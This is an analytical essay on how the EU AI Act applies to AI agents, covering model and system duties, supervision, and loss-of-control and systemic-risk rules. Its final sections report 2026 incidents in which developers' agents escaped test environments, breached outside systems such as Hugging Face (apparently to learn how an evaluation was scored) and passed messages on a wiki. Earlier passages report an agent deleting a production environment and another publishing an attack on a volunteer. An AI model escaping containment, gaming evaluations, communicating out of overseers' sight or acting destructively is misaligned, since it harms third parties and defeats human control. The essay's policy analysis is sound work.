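According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the definition of substantial modification does not cover an agent picking tools from a documented list, adapting within a session or looking up documents, as long as the provider foresaw, tested and documented this behaviour. It may well cover an agent that keeps training on its customers' data, although Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

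Gradual drift is the difficult case. The hotel's agent might store a note each time the manager turns down a candidate. If she turns down two people who could not work nights, a year later the agent may be giving low rankings to anyone who mentions young children, even though nobody has released an update or retrained the model. The change probably affects compliance, since the agent may now discriminate, but it has no specific date, and the provider may not know about it.

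The test in the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, does not fit this case either. A software change creates a new product if three conditions hold:

- The change alters the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the initial risk assessment did not anticipate.
- The nature of the hazard has changed or the risk has increased.
- Someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

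These conditions suit a software update with a release date. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that drift is continuous, and that the same copy of an agent can change without anyone supplying it again. The paper calls this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current rules.

The paper concludes that companies cannot lawfully sell high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced, because they cannot show that such an agent still behaves as it did when they assessed it. The paper presents this as already the law in April 2026. But under the AI Omnibus, the relevant requirements for Annex III uses do not start until December 2027.

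The conclusion is also limited to changes in behaviour that are "untraceable". To make changes traceable, the paper recommends saving versions of an agent's tools, memory and policies at regular intervals, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassessing it when the difference passes a set threshold. A provider could also clear the agent's memory after every task. The agent would be less useful, since it would have to relearn the hotel's routines each time, but it could still lawfully rank applicants if it met the other requirements.

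### Accuracy and robustness

Under Article 15, high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently. Gardhouse and colleagues think the accuracy requirement fits agents poorly because it assumes a standard of correctness. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where no single allocation is correct because the agent has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. The consistency requirement adds little, because evaluators usually measure consistency as variation in accuracy or robustness over time. The technical standards offer metrics and methods but no threshold at which an agent is accurate enough to sell, so they will not resolve this problem either.

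The argument is convincing for an open-ended task as a whole, but much less so for its parts. No test could show that the hotel's agent sorted out the staffing problem with 90% accuracy. A tester could still check whether it read the applicants' qualifications correctly, how well its ranking agrees with those of experienced recruiters, and whether its rota respects legal rest periods. A housing agent that misreads an applicant's income has made a mistake under any definition of fairness. But the provider would have to choose which parts to measure, and might choose the easy ones.

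A good test result in one workplace may also be a poor guide to how an agent will perform in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers for the drinks that staff wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Models have improved since, but the same system performed very differently in two offices, and a provider would normally test a high-risk agent in only a few settings before selling it.

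Robustness suits agents better, since it concerns stable behaviour under changing conditions. The paper criticises Article 15 for treating robustness mainly as resistance to technical faults, to be remedied with backups and fail-safe plans. Adaptive pricing algorithms at German petrol stations learned to collude and raised margins. No technical fault had occurred, so a backup would not have helped. Article 9's continuous risk management is more suitable, but it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving information.

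*Ahead of the Curve* concluded that the technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The more recent *AI Agents Under EU Law* quotes this conclusion but gives a somewhat more positive assessment. It reports that the draft standard on risk management requires providers to take a system's autonomy into account, though most of the drafts were still confidential when the paper appeared. In a later article, *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) ask the Commission to ensure that the standards explicitly cover agents, including how to judge performance on tasks without a clear baseline.

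### Logs and human oversight

High-risk systems must record their operation automatically, which matters more for agents because they take many steps that nobody watches. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that issues a refund within seconds. The company may later have to explain which model ran, what data it used, which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it.

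A useful log for the hotel would contain the manager's instruction, the files the agent opened, the criteria it used for the ranking and every message it sent. It should also separate what the manager requested from what the agent started on its own. An inspector could then see whether the agent moved shifts because of people's availability or their lateness. But the Act requires such a log only for high-risk systems. If the software company has excluded recruitment, the Act does not require the log that would show its agent recruiting.

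Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can monitor them, override their output and halt them in a safe state, for example with a stop button. Gardhouse and colleagues call this naive for agents, because people may be unable to follow an agent's actions in real time and some actions cannot be undone. By the time the hotel's manager opens her inbox, thirty-six people have received a rejection, and stopping the agent would not recall the emails. The damage can be much greater. According to Gardhouse and Oueslati, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. Constant supervision might prevent such accidents, but it would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

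*AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes setting limits outside the model. An instruction such as "do not reject anyone" is unreliable because the model may not follow it. If the agent has no permission to email applicants, it cannot reject them by email, whatever the model produces. For actions that cannot be undone, the agent can wait for approval while it continues with work that does not depend on the decision. The hotel's agent could hold back the rejections and contact temp agencies in the meantime.

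This answers much of the objection, especially since Article 14 requires such measures only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate. But it works only if the person reads what she approves, and a manager who gets thirty requests a day may start to accept them all. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a warning by the legal scholar Fink that the human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures she could not realistically have prevented.

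How much the hotel would have to do is also disputed. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that providers must design an agent for oversight, but that deployers need not carry out the measures the provider specifies, beyond assigning competent people. That reading is open to challenge, because deployers must use a high-risk system according to its instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. But the Act does not clearly require a deployer to set up a complex approval process, and the deployer decides which files an agent can open and what it may do alone.

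Customers currently have little information to base such decisions on. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 products, as finding that fewer than 20% of agent developers disclose formal safety policies and fewer than 10% report external safety evaluations. These percentages may come from an earlier edition of the index, so they are only a rough guide. Providers of high-risk agents will have to give deployers much more information, including the agent's known limitations, but a general agent will not come with that information if its provider has excluded every high-risk use.

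### The case for classifying by domain

Despite these problems, *AI Agents Under EU Law* defends the Act's basic approach. The paper sorts agents into nine kinds, from customer service to clinical work, and finds that the vast majority have the same design, a language model that calls tools. They differ in their field of use, the actions they take and the people whose rights they affect. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes is not. On this view, the law should ignore the architecture, because an applicant who loses a job through a bad ranking suffers the same harm whatever software produced the ranking.

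A special tier for agents would be awkward because lawmakers would have to define how much autonomy makes a system an agent, and revise the definition as designs changed. The tier's duties would also apply to an agent that books train tickets but not to a simple program that scores loan applicants.

The defence works well for agents that a company sells for a particular job, which probably includes most recruitment agents. It is weaker for general agents, because the Act's duties depend on the provider's intended purpose and not directly on the effects on people. The hotel's forty applicants suffer the same harm whether or not the software company excluded recruitment, but the exclusion may determine whether anyone has a provider's duties towards them.

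Some harms to people also fall outside the uses listed in Annex III. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe an agent running on the software OpenClaw that, in February 2026, wrote and published an article attacking a volunteer who had turned down its contribution to a software project.

Other cases are hard to classify even when the agent's task is known. Gardhouse and colleagues ask whether an agent that trains staff inside a company falls under vocational training, and whether an agent that analyses leases becomes high-risk when the lease ends up in court. They also cite a study in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. That study is weak evidence about agents under the present Act because it dates from March 2023, before lawmakers agreed on the final text, and covered AI systems in general.

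*AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that providers start with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A provider can do this for an agent with ten fixed tools, but not for one that browses the web and writes and runs its own code, because nobody can list everything such an agent might do. The provider would have to remove some of that agent's tools or prepare it for the high-risk requirements from the start.

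## Do the model rules and the use rules fit together?

Suppose a start-up licenses a general-purpose model from a large developer and builds a tool on it that ranks job applicants. The tool is high-risk, so the start-up must carry out a conformity assessment. The developer has its own duties for the model, however its customers use it. Part of what the start-up has to show depends on how the developer trained the model, so the two sets of rules work together only if the developer gives the start-up enough information.

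According to Recital 97, the developer has both sets of duties if it sells its own ranking tool. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) likewise treat a model as placed on the market when a company uses it only internally, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank that trained a general-purpose model only to decide on loans would therefore have duties for the model as well as for the loan system.

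### Where a model ends and a system begins

Recital 97's test is whether someone has added parts, such as a user interface, to the model. This works well for a chat window but less well for what the start-up buys. The start-up sends each CV to the developer's servers through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The developer may run a filter on the text and let the model search the web before it answers. The filter and the search tool come with the trained network but are not part of it.

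The guidelines list access through an API as a way of placing a model on the market. One could argue that a model with a filter and a search tool is already a system, which would make the developer a system provider too and raise the question of the system's intended purpose. The developer could reply that the start-up still has to add everything an employer would see. That reply seems right for a model with only a filter, but it gets weaker as developers add more tools.

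In practice, the model rules already cover systems to some extent. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Code of Practice, the voluntary code for model providers, requires them to test the most advanced models with tools attached, including as part of agents. But the model developer chooses the tools for those tests, and they may be very different from the start-up's.

A developer outside the EU can also pass its model duties to a customer. According to the European Commission, if the developer first supplies the model outside the EU and clearly rules out any use in the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider. That company would then have to document a model it did not train. An employer faces the same difficulty under Article 25 if it ignores a vendor's exclusion of high-risk uses.

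### What the developer must pass on

Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer to give companies that intend to build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, the acceptable use policy, the format and maximum size of inputs, the technical means of integrating the model, and the type and origin of the training data and how the developer curated it.

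That is a good start for an engineer, but the start-up needs more for a conformity assessment.

| High-risk requirement | What Annex XII supplies | What the start-up still needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suitable training data | Type, origin and curation of the data | Enough detail to look for bias against groups of applicants |
| Accuracy | Nothing about ranking applicants | Test results, which it can produce itself |
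| Human oversight | Intended tasks and acceptable uses | Known failure patterns, and help in interpreting a ranking |
| Consistent performance | Versions of relevant software | Warning before the developer changes the model |

The annex does not cover the developer's own test results, which go in a separate file that the developer keeps for the authorities under Article 53(1)(a). The start-up could argue that Annex XII is only a minimum and that Article 53(1)(b) entitles it to whatever information it needs to comply. The developer would answer that it cannot tailor its documentation to every customer's legal duties, and that the Act protects its trade secrets. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the disclosures are not detailed enough for the hands-on oversight that agents need under Article 14. This seems right for failure patterns, which the start-up might not discover until the tool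 has rejected people.

Under Article 10, developers who do not use techniques that involve training AI models must meet the data requirements only for the data they use for testing. The start-up could argue that this applies to it because it only wrote instructions for a finished model, in which case the missing detail about training data would matter less. A regulator would probably reject that argument, because the tool depends on a trained model and a company could otherwise avoid the rules on training data by buying its model instead of building one.

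The start-up can get more from the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires it to have with the developer. That agreement must cover the information and access the start-up needs to comply fully, which goes well beyond Annex XII. The AI Omnibus also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The start-up may still have little bargaining power against a developer with thousands of customers and a standard contract, but it can now point out that the developer risks a fine too.

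The two provisions treat open-source models differently. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from Article 53(1)(b) unless the model has systemic risk. The European Commission justifies this partly by the transparency of such models, though it concedes that an open release may reveal little about the training data. Developers must still publish a summary of that data. Article 25(4) has no exemption for open-source models. If the start-up downloads a free model, it has no right to Annex XII documentation, but it apparently needs a written agreement with the developer, who may not know the start-up exists.

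Under *Article 75*, a market surveillance authority can ask the AI Office for help if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model. The AI Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. The authority might therefore learn about a weakness in the model that the start-up had asked about without getting an answer.

The start-up could probably put together a decent file by testing its tool thoroughly and negotiating a good contract. Annex XII alone would not be enough, mainly because of the training data.

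### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

The start-up may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on its own data. The Act does not specify when this makes a company the provider of a new model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider if its change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative test for such a change is whether the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

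For the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, which took about 1.02 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the threshold is 3.4 × 10^24. The start-up trains the model on 200,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 600 million tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute then gives:

6 × (10^11 parameters) × (6 × 10^8 tokens) = 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP.

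This is about 1/9,400 of the threshold. To cross it, the start-up would need about 5.7 trillion tokens, a third of what the developer used. The number of parameters doesn't affect this fraction, because a larger model increases the compute needed for the original training and the fine-tuning in the same proportion. The Commission chose a relative threshold so that companies that modify small models would not be at a disadvantage. It acknowledges that few modifications currently cross the threshold.

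Annex XII does not require the developer to disclose a model's training compute. A company that does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 otherwise. For a model without systemic risk that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the normal threshold is a third of that, or 3 × 10^24, while the fixed one is 3.3 × 10^22, about 90 times lower. Two companies could therefore do identical work on that model, and only the one that could not estimate the training compute would become a provider.

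A new provider's duties normally cover only the modification, such as documenting the added data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is also classed as having it, and the new provider takes on the duties for systemic-risk models. The threshold does not apply to the original developer, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The developer already has duties for the model, however. It can also be unclear who modified a model, for example when a customer fine-tunes it through an API. Under the guidelines, control over the model's weights (its trained parameters) is an important factor, and the developer often keeps that control.

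The test is weak because the amount of compute used to modify a model doesn't show how much its behavior changed. For example, a short training run can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat whoever did this as the provider of a new model, but a company that relied on the compute calculation would not expect that.

The threshold does little harm in the case of the CV-ranking tool, because the start-up is already the provider of a high-risk system and must check the 200,000 CVs for bias as training data. The threshold causes difficulty when a company fine-tunes a model on CVs and sells the result to ten makers of recruitment software. Because the company is below the threshold, Article 53(1)(b) does not require it to describe its changes, and the original developer may not know what they were. The ten buyers would have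 to rely on Article 25(4), which is a good reason for the Omnibus to have added models to that article.

### Gaps and overlaps

The table shows how the two regimes combine for four products. Training compute is in FLOP.

| Product | Main duties for the model | Main duties for the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CV-ranking tool on a model with systemic risk | Documentation, and assessing and reducing systemic risks | All high-risk requirements |
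| CV-ranking tool on a small language model (10^22) | Normally none | All high-risk requirements |
| Spam filter on a model with systemic risk | As for the first tool | None |
| Companion app for teenagers on a mid-sized model (10^24) | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | A notice that it is a machine |

The small model behind the second tool is not a major problem, because the tool's provider must test the tool for recruitment anyway, though this will be harder if the model's developer has gone out of business or never wrote any documentation. The real gap is the companion app. The use rules allow it to go on sale without an assessment, and the model rules do not require one either, because its model is too small for the systemic-risk rules. Many models are in this middle range or above it. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model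 or not* reports that when the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used more than 10^23 FLOP, with another 126 possible cases.

The Act sometimes imposes a duty on a company that is badly placed to fulfil it. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of stopping an agent from reproducing sensitive training data or generating prohibited content. The model's developer can do this more reliably than dozens of companies that each add their own filter, yet the high-risk requirements apply to the system's provider. The ban on intimate images raises the same problem. A company that builds an image editor on someone else's model usually cannot clean the training data or train the model to refuse. It can filter the output, though, and under the recital its measures need only be reasonable for the specific system.

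There is also a mismatch in the other direction. The Code of Practice requires developers of the most advanced models to consider the risk that people lose control of those models. But the most effective limit on an agent may be its permissions, which are set by the company that builds or uses it. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Code gives developers little concrete guidance on oversight and does not mention model-level emergency stops.

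Duplicated work is mostly a problem for large developers. OpenAI has to assess GPT models for systemic risks and ChatGPT for the risks covered by the Digital Services Act (DSA). If ChatGPT is also high-risk, OpenAI must manage the risks of every Annex III use it has not excluded. Much of this work does not overlap, since testing whether a model helps with biological weapons does not measure how well it ranks nurses. But both the Code and the DSA cover manipulation. The recitals of the EU's amending regulation make the DSA assessment the starting point for services like ChatGPT and say authorities should take each other's fines into account. They also say that authorities may use information from proceedings under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The Commission enforces both laws for ChatGPT, so it could hold evidence of a breach of the AI Act that it cannot use without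 OpenAI's consent.

Incidents can also lead to parallel reports. If the start-up's tool fails seriously because of a flaw in a model with systemic risk, the start-up reports to a national authority and the model's developer reports to the AI Office, and each report may cover only part of what happened.

### Who supervises what

The 2024 version of Article 75 already gave the AI Office powers over systems whose provider had also developed the model. The Omnibus made those powers exclusive and extended them to systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. A developer can therefore no longer change its supervisor by putting the model in one subsidiary and the chatbot in another. The start-up stays under national supervision because it uses another group's model, so two nearly identical CV-ranking tools can have different supervisors.

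There are four exceptions. The AI Office is not responsible for systems related to products under Annex I, critical infrastructure systems in Annex III, or Annex III systems in the administration of justice. The fourth exception covers systems provided by police authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)". For a system that runs on its provider's own model, the result by area is roughly as follows.

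| Annex III area | Who supervises the provider |
| --- | --- |
| Biometrics, education, employment | AI Office |
| Critical infrastructure | National authority |
| Essential services, including credit scoring | AI Office, or a national authority if a financial institution provides the system for its financial services |
| Law enforcement, migration and border control | AI Office, unless a police or border authority is the provider |
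| Administration of justice | National authority |
| Elections and voting | AI Office |

The exception for the police depends on who provides the system, not on who uses it. If a developer sells the police a tool for evaluating evidence that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the police force. The exception would apply only if the police themselves provided a system based on their own general-purpose model, which few forces are likely to train. Its wording is also puzzling because it refers to Article 74(6), which deals with financial institutions. Taken literally, that reference would leave the police and border authorities with no exception. The table reflects the assumption that lawmakers meant the condition to limit only the part about financial institutions.

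If a general assistant is high-risk because its provider excludes no uses, not even managing a power grid's safety, it is arguably a critical infrastructure system. The whole assistant would then move to national supervision. A court would more likely divide supervision by use, but the exception for infrastructure refers to "AI systems" without any such division. The exception for justice, by contrast, applies only "as regards the administration of justice".

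This problem does not arise for ChatGPT. The AI Office also has sole authority over systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the DSA. The four exceptions do not apply to these systems, and it does not matter who developed the model. Since ChatGPT was designated in August 2026, the AI Office has supervised OpenAI for it, even if judges use it. If a rival without that designation sold judges an assistant built on its own model, a national authority would supervise the rival.

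In all these cases, the AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group, so national authorities still supervise most employers who use ChatGPT.

The amendment left Article 75(2) unchanged. This rule covers general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly "for at least one purpose that is classified as high-risk". If national authorities have sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the Act, they must cooperate with the AI Office to evaluate it and inform the other authorities. The wording closely resembles the test in Article Z, the rejected 2023 proposal, but it determines only when authorities must cooperate.

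Chatbot providers could also argue that Article 75 refers to what a system can be used for, so lawmakers must have left that wording out of Article 6's classification rules deliberately. A regulator could answer that Article 75(2) would have little purpose if general-purpose systems were rarely high-risk. That answer is weaker, because Article 75(2) could still apply when these systems break other rules, such as the transparency duties.

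Since the Omnibus, Article 75(2) probably matters most for general-purpose systems that run on another company's model, such as the office agent described earlier. For a system under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, a national authority can only ask the AI Office to act.

### How many people do the supervising

In *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation to national governments, the European Commission estimated that its wider remit would require 53 additional full-time posts to supervise these systems, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. If the work stayed national, it estimated that the member states would need 117 posts between them. Both estimates were for the proposal, before lawmakers settled the final text.

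| Staff | Number |
| --- | --- |
| AI Office, late 2025 | 125, against a goal of 140 |
| AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models, July 2026 | 36 |
| That unit, as recommended by the experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice | 100 |
| Everyone implementing the Act at the AI Office, as recommended by the same experts | 200 |
| Germany's national authority, under a 2025 draft law | 100 |

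The figure of 36 comes from The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, and the others from Gardhouse and colleagues. The total of 125 includes units that promote robotics and AI for social benefit, so it overstates the number of supervisors. Gardhouse and colleagues also compare the AI Office with METR, a research organisation of about 30 people with the much narrower task of evaluating advanced models. The unit of 36 is slightly larger than METR, but it also has to deal with weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

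Low pay makes it harder for the AI Office to recruit. Its senior technical staff earn the equivalent of $52,000 to $109,000, while the UK's AI Security Institute pays $126,000 to $175,000 for comparable roles. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure. It also lets the AI Office recover the full cost of supervision, including staff costs, from companies that break the rules, but only after a successful case, which the AI Office needs staff to bring.

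Central supervision is still a reasonable choice. Few of the 27 member states could hire enough specialists to examine a leading chatbot, and the AI Office, which supervises the model, already knows much of what it needs to supervise the chatbot. But a single understaffed office can delay enforcement across the EU. Some may also worry about the AI Office's independence, because it is part of the European Commission, which has political and trade interests. The Commission replies that it already enforces competition law and other digital laws in the same way.

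### Is the combination incoherent?

Critics can point out that the Act uses two unrelated tests, a provider's stated purpose and a model's capabilities, and that a dangerous product may pass both. Gardhouse and colleagues trace the problem to regulating "technical artifacts", meaning models and systems, instead of the settings where agents work. New permissions can make an agent more dangerous without changing the result of either test.

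The case for having both tests is that they address different risks and different companies. A biased ranking of job applicants harms them even if a small model produced it, and only someone who knows the job can judge whether the ranking is any good. A model that helps people build weapons is dangerous whatever uses its customers advertise, and its developer is best placed to discover the danger. EU law already makes a similar split by regulating chemicals separately from the toys that contain them. A single test would have to ignore one of these risks or put every product through both kinds of assessment.

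This is a good defence of having two regimes, but it does not justify the poor connection between them. Chemicals law works partly because suppliers must pass on safety information that the next manufacturer can use. Under the AI Act, the start-up gets a general description of the model and has to negotiate for the rest. The Omnibus improved this by adding models to Article 25(4) and backing the duty with fines, but the effect now depends largely on whether authorities enforce it against large developers. No contract can help with the companion app, though, because neither its maker nor the model's developer has to assess its effect on teenagers.

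## Does the Act address loss of control and catastrophic harm?

None of the uses in Annex III concerns weapons that could kill large numbers of people or AI models that people can no longer control, so these dangers fall mainly under the rules for the most advanced models. Those rules had an early test in 2026, when agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got out of their evaluation environments and into other organisations' systems.

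### What the tiers leave out

The closest entry in Annex III is critical infrastructure, which covers AI systems that a provider intends as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Software that monitors a water main for dangerous pressure would be high-risk. A chatbot that helps someone attack the water company would not be high-risk under this entry, because its provider does not intend it as a safety component. Recital 55 also excludes components used only for cybersecurity, so an agent that a power company uses to look for weaknesses in its own network would normally not be high-risk.

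The Commission could not close this gap by updating the list, because Article 7 lets it add uses only within the eight existing areas. None of the nine bans concerns weapons or loss of control, and the Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

The high-risk duties might still incidentally cover some catastrophic risks. From December 2027, the provider of a general assistant that is high-risk under the draft guidelines would have to evaluate the health and safety risks from foreseeable misuse, and questions about pathogens are certainly foreseeable. But the provider could end this duty by excluding recruitment, exam grading and the other listed uses, which are unrelated to pathogens.

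### What counts as a systemic risk

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk has three features:

- It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
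- It can spread at scale across the value chain, for example through the products that companies build on a model.

Recital 110's examples of systemic risks from general-purpose AI models include offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves or train other models, problems controlling a model that does not do what people intend, and lower barriers to developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The recital is not binding, but it leaves little doubt that lawmakers had loss of control and mass-casualty weapons in mind.

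The definition of systemic risk fits an accident in a laboratory less well than it fits a released model that helps people make weapons. An agent that breaks out of its developer's computers has not spread through anybody's product, so a provider could argue that the accident is serious but not systemic. A regulator could answer that every product that uses the model will have the tendency behind the accident. That seems a good answer if the developer plans to release the model.

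The first feature may cause more trouble over time, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. A model as capable as today's best will fall behind in a few years but will be just as useful to someone who wants to make a weapon. The compute threshold keeps such models in the class for now, but the Commission can raise it. A specialised model, such as one that only designs proteins, would probably not count as general-purpose. Protein design is also not an Annex III use, so neither set of rules would normally apply to that model.

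### What the most advanced models' providers must do

Article 55 gives every provider of a model with systemic risk four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
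- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties are short and general. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice sets out a procedure for meeting them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code. The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

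A signatory with a new model has to go through roughly these steps:

1. **Write a framework.** The company describes how it will assess risks, who is responsible, and what level of risk it will accept.
2. **Identify the risks.** It starts with the four named ones and looks for others, such as risks to fundamental rights.
3. **Analyse them.** It develops scenarios, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. For loss of control, it might put an agent in a sealed environment and check whether it tries to copy itself or avoid being shut down.
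4. **Decide whether each risk is acceptable.** It compares the results with the limits in its framework and leaves a safety margin.
5. **Act on the decision.** It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or keep it off the market.
6. **Report and keep watching.** It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, though the full version may follow up to 15 business days later if an interim one arrives on time. It then monitors the model and reports serious incidents.

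Independent evaluators must take part in the testing unless the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The company must also divide responsibility for risk internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. A product manager who wants to release a model should therefore not be the only person checking whether it is safe.

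When the Code came out in July 2025, Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that has not signed still has the duties in Article 55 and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. The Commission suggests that such companies compare their measures with the Code's and explain any gaps, and warns that they may get more requests for information. Signing gives the AI Office a fixed set of commitments to check, but it does not prove compliance.

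### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The Code requires providers to set limits but largely lets them choose the levels. Suppose two companies measure how much their models help untrained people complete a difficult laboratory task. Without AI, 10% succeed. One company promises stronger safeguards if the success rate reaches 40%, and the other promises them at 70%. If both models raise the rate to 50%, only the first company has to strengthen its safeguards, although the danger is the same.

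Gardhouse and colleagues warn that so much discretion, together with industry's role in writing standards, could weaken the constraints on agents. Companies also compete, so a developer that sets a strict limit may have to delay a product while a rival with a looser limit goes ahead. The dispute over intended purpose raises a similar problem, because a company's own documents help determine its duties there too.

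Providers must justify the limits they choose, and the AI Office can examine the justification and decide that a framework does not satisfy Article 55. There is also no accepted figure that lawmakers could have put in the Act. Tests of dangerous capabilities change from year to year, so a number from 2023 would probably have been useless by 2026. Letting developers propose limits makes sense if somebody with enough expertise can reject bad ones, but that would be hard for an evaluation unit with 36 people.

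OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company's practices align with the Code. Regulators can measure the company against such a document, but a company that fails to meet its own limits has an incentive to revise them. The Code lets providers update their frameworks, so the AI Office has to judge whether a change reflects better evidence or just pressure to meet a launch date.

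### The incidents of 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. The registry stopped accepting new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI says its agents used the site to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to gather public information. It says it could not confirm independent researchers' claim that the agents had also tried to exploit security flaws.

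Other OpenAI agents spent two months on an abandoned German-language wiki, where they left about 18,000 posts and passed messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September.

The most serious incident came in July, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research organisation METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Tech Policy Press reported that experts saw the incident as an example of two long-predicted dangers, losing control of advanced AI and AI carrying out cyberattacks. Both are among the four risks in the Code.

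Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that its models had got into the systems of three other organisations. According to Soares, Google reported on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, mistaking them for part of the exercise.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they matter because a more capable model that escaped in the same way might be harder to stop, and because nobody had sold these agents as attack tools. The Hugging Face incident looks the same under the tiers whether the escaped agent was built for recruitment, travel bookings or research.

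### Does the Act apply before release?

The Commission told Soares that the duties for advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle", from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, so on this view the duties begin many months before anyone can buy the model.

The product-law objection starts from Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. The Act defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Under Recital 97, models used only for research, development or prototyping before release should not count as general-purpose AI models. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models raises complex questions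 because the Act is product legislation. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act clearly does not cover development and testing.

The Commission also has good textual arguments. Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development. Recital 114 calls for evaluations, particularly before a model's first release. A provider must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, which may be before training ends. Recital 97 states that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties.

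The two sides disagree less than they seem to about models that the provider eventually releases. Suppose a company starts training a model in January, tests it in June and sells it from September. Even if the AI Office has no power over the company in June, it can ask in September what the company did to assess and reduce risks during development. A company that skipped the tests in June can't argue that its duties started only in September, because Article 55 requires work that it could have done only before then.

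The Act is harder to apply to experiments with a model that a company never sells than to tests of a new version of a product already on sale. OpenAI says that an internal research model it never released was chiefly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. However, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) names OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, as one of the two models involved.

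The Commission could try to reach a research model in three ways.

One approach is to treat it as a version of a model that is already on the market. If OpenAI's research model shared its large pre-training run with a product, the Commission would count the two as the same model. The testing exemption would then fit poorly, because the model would have reached the market before the test. But if that product came out before August 2025, the research model might also benefit from the August 2027 deadline for older models.

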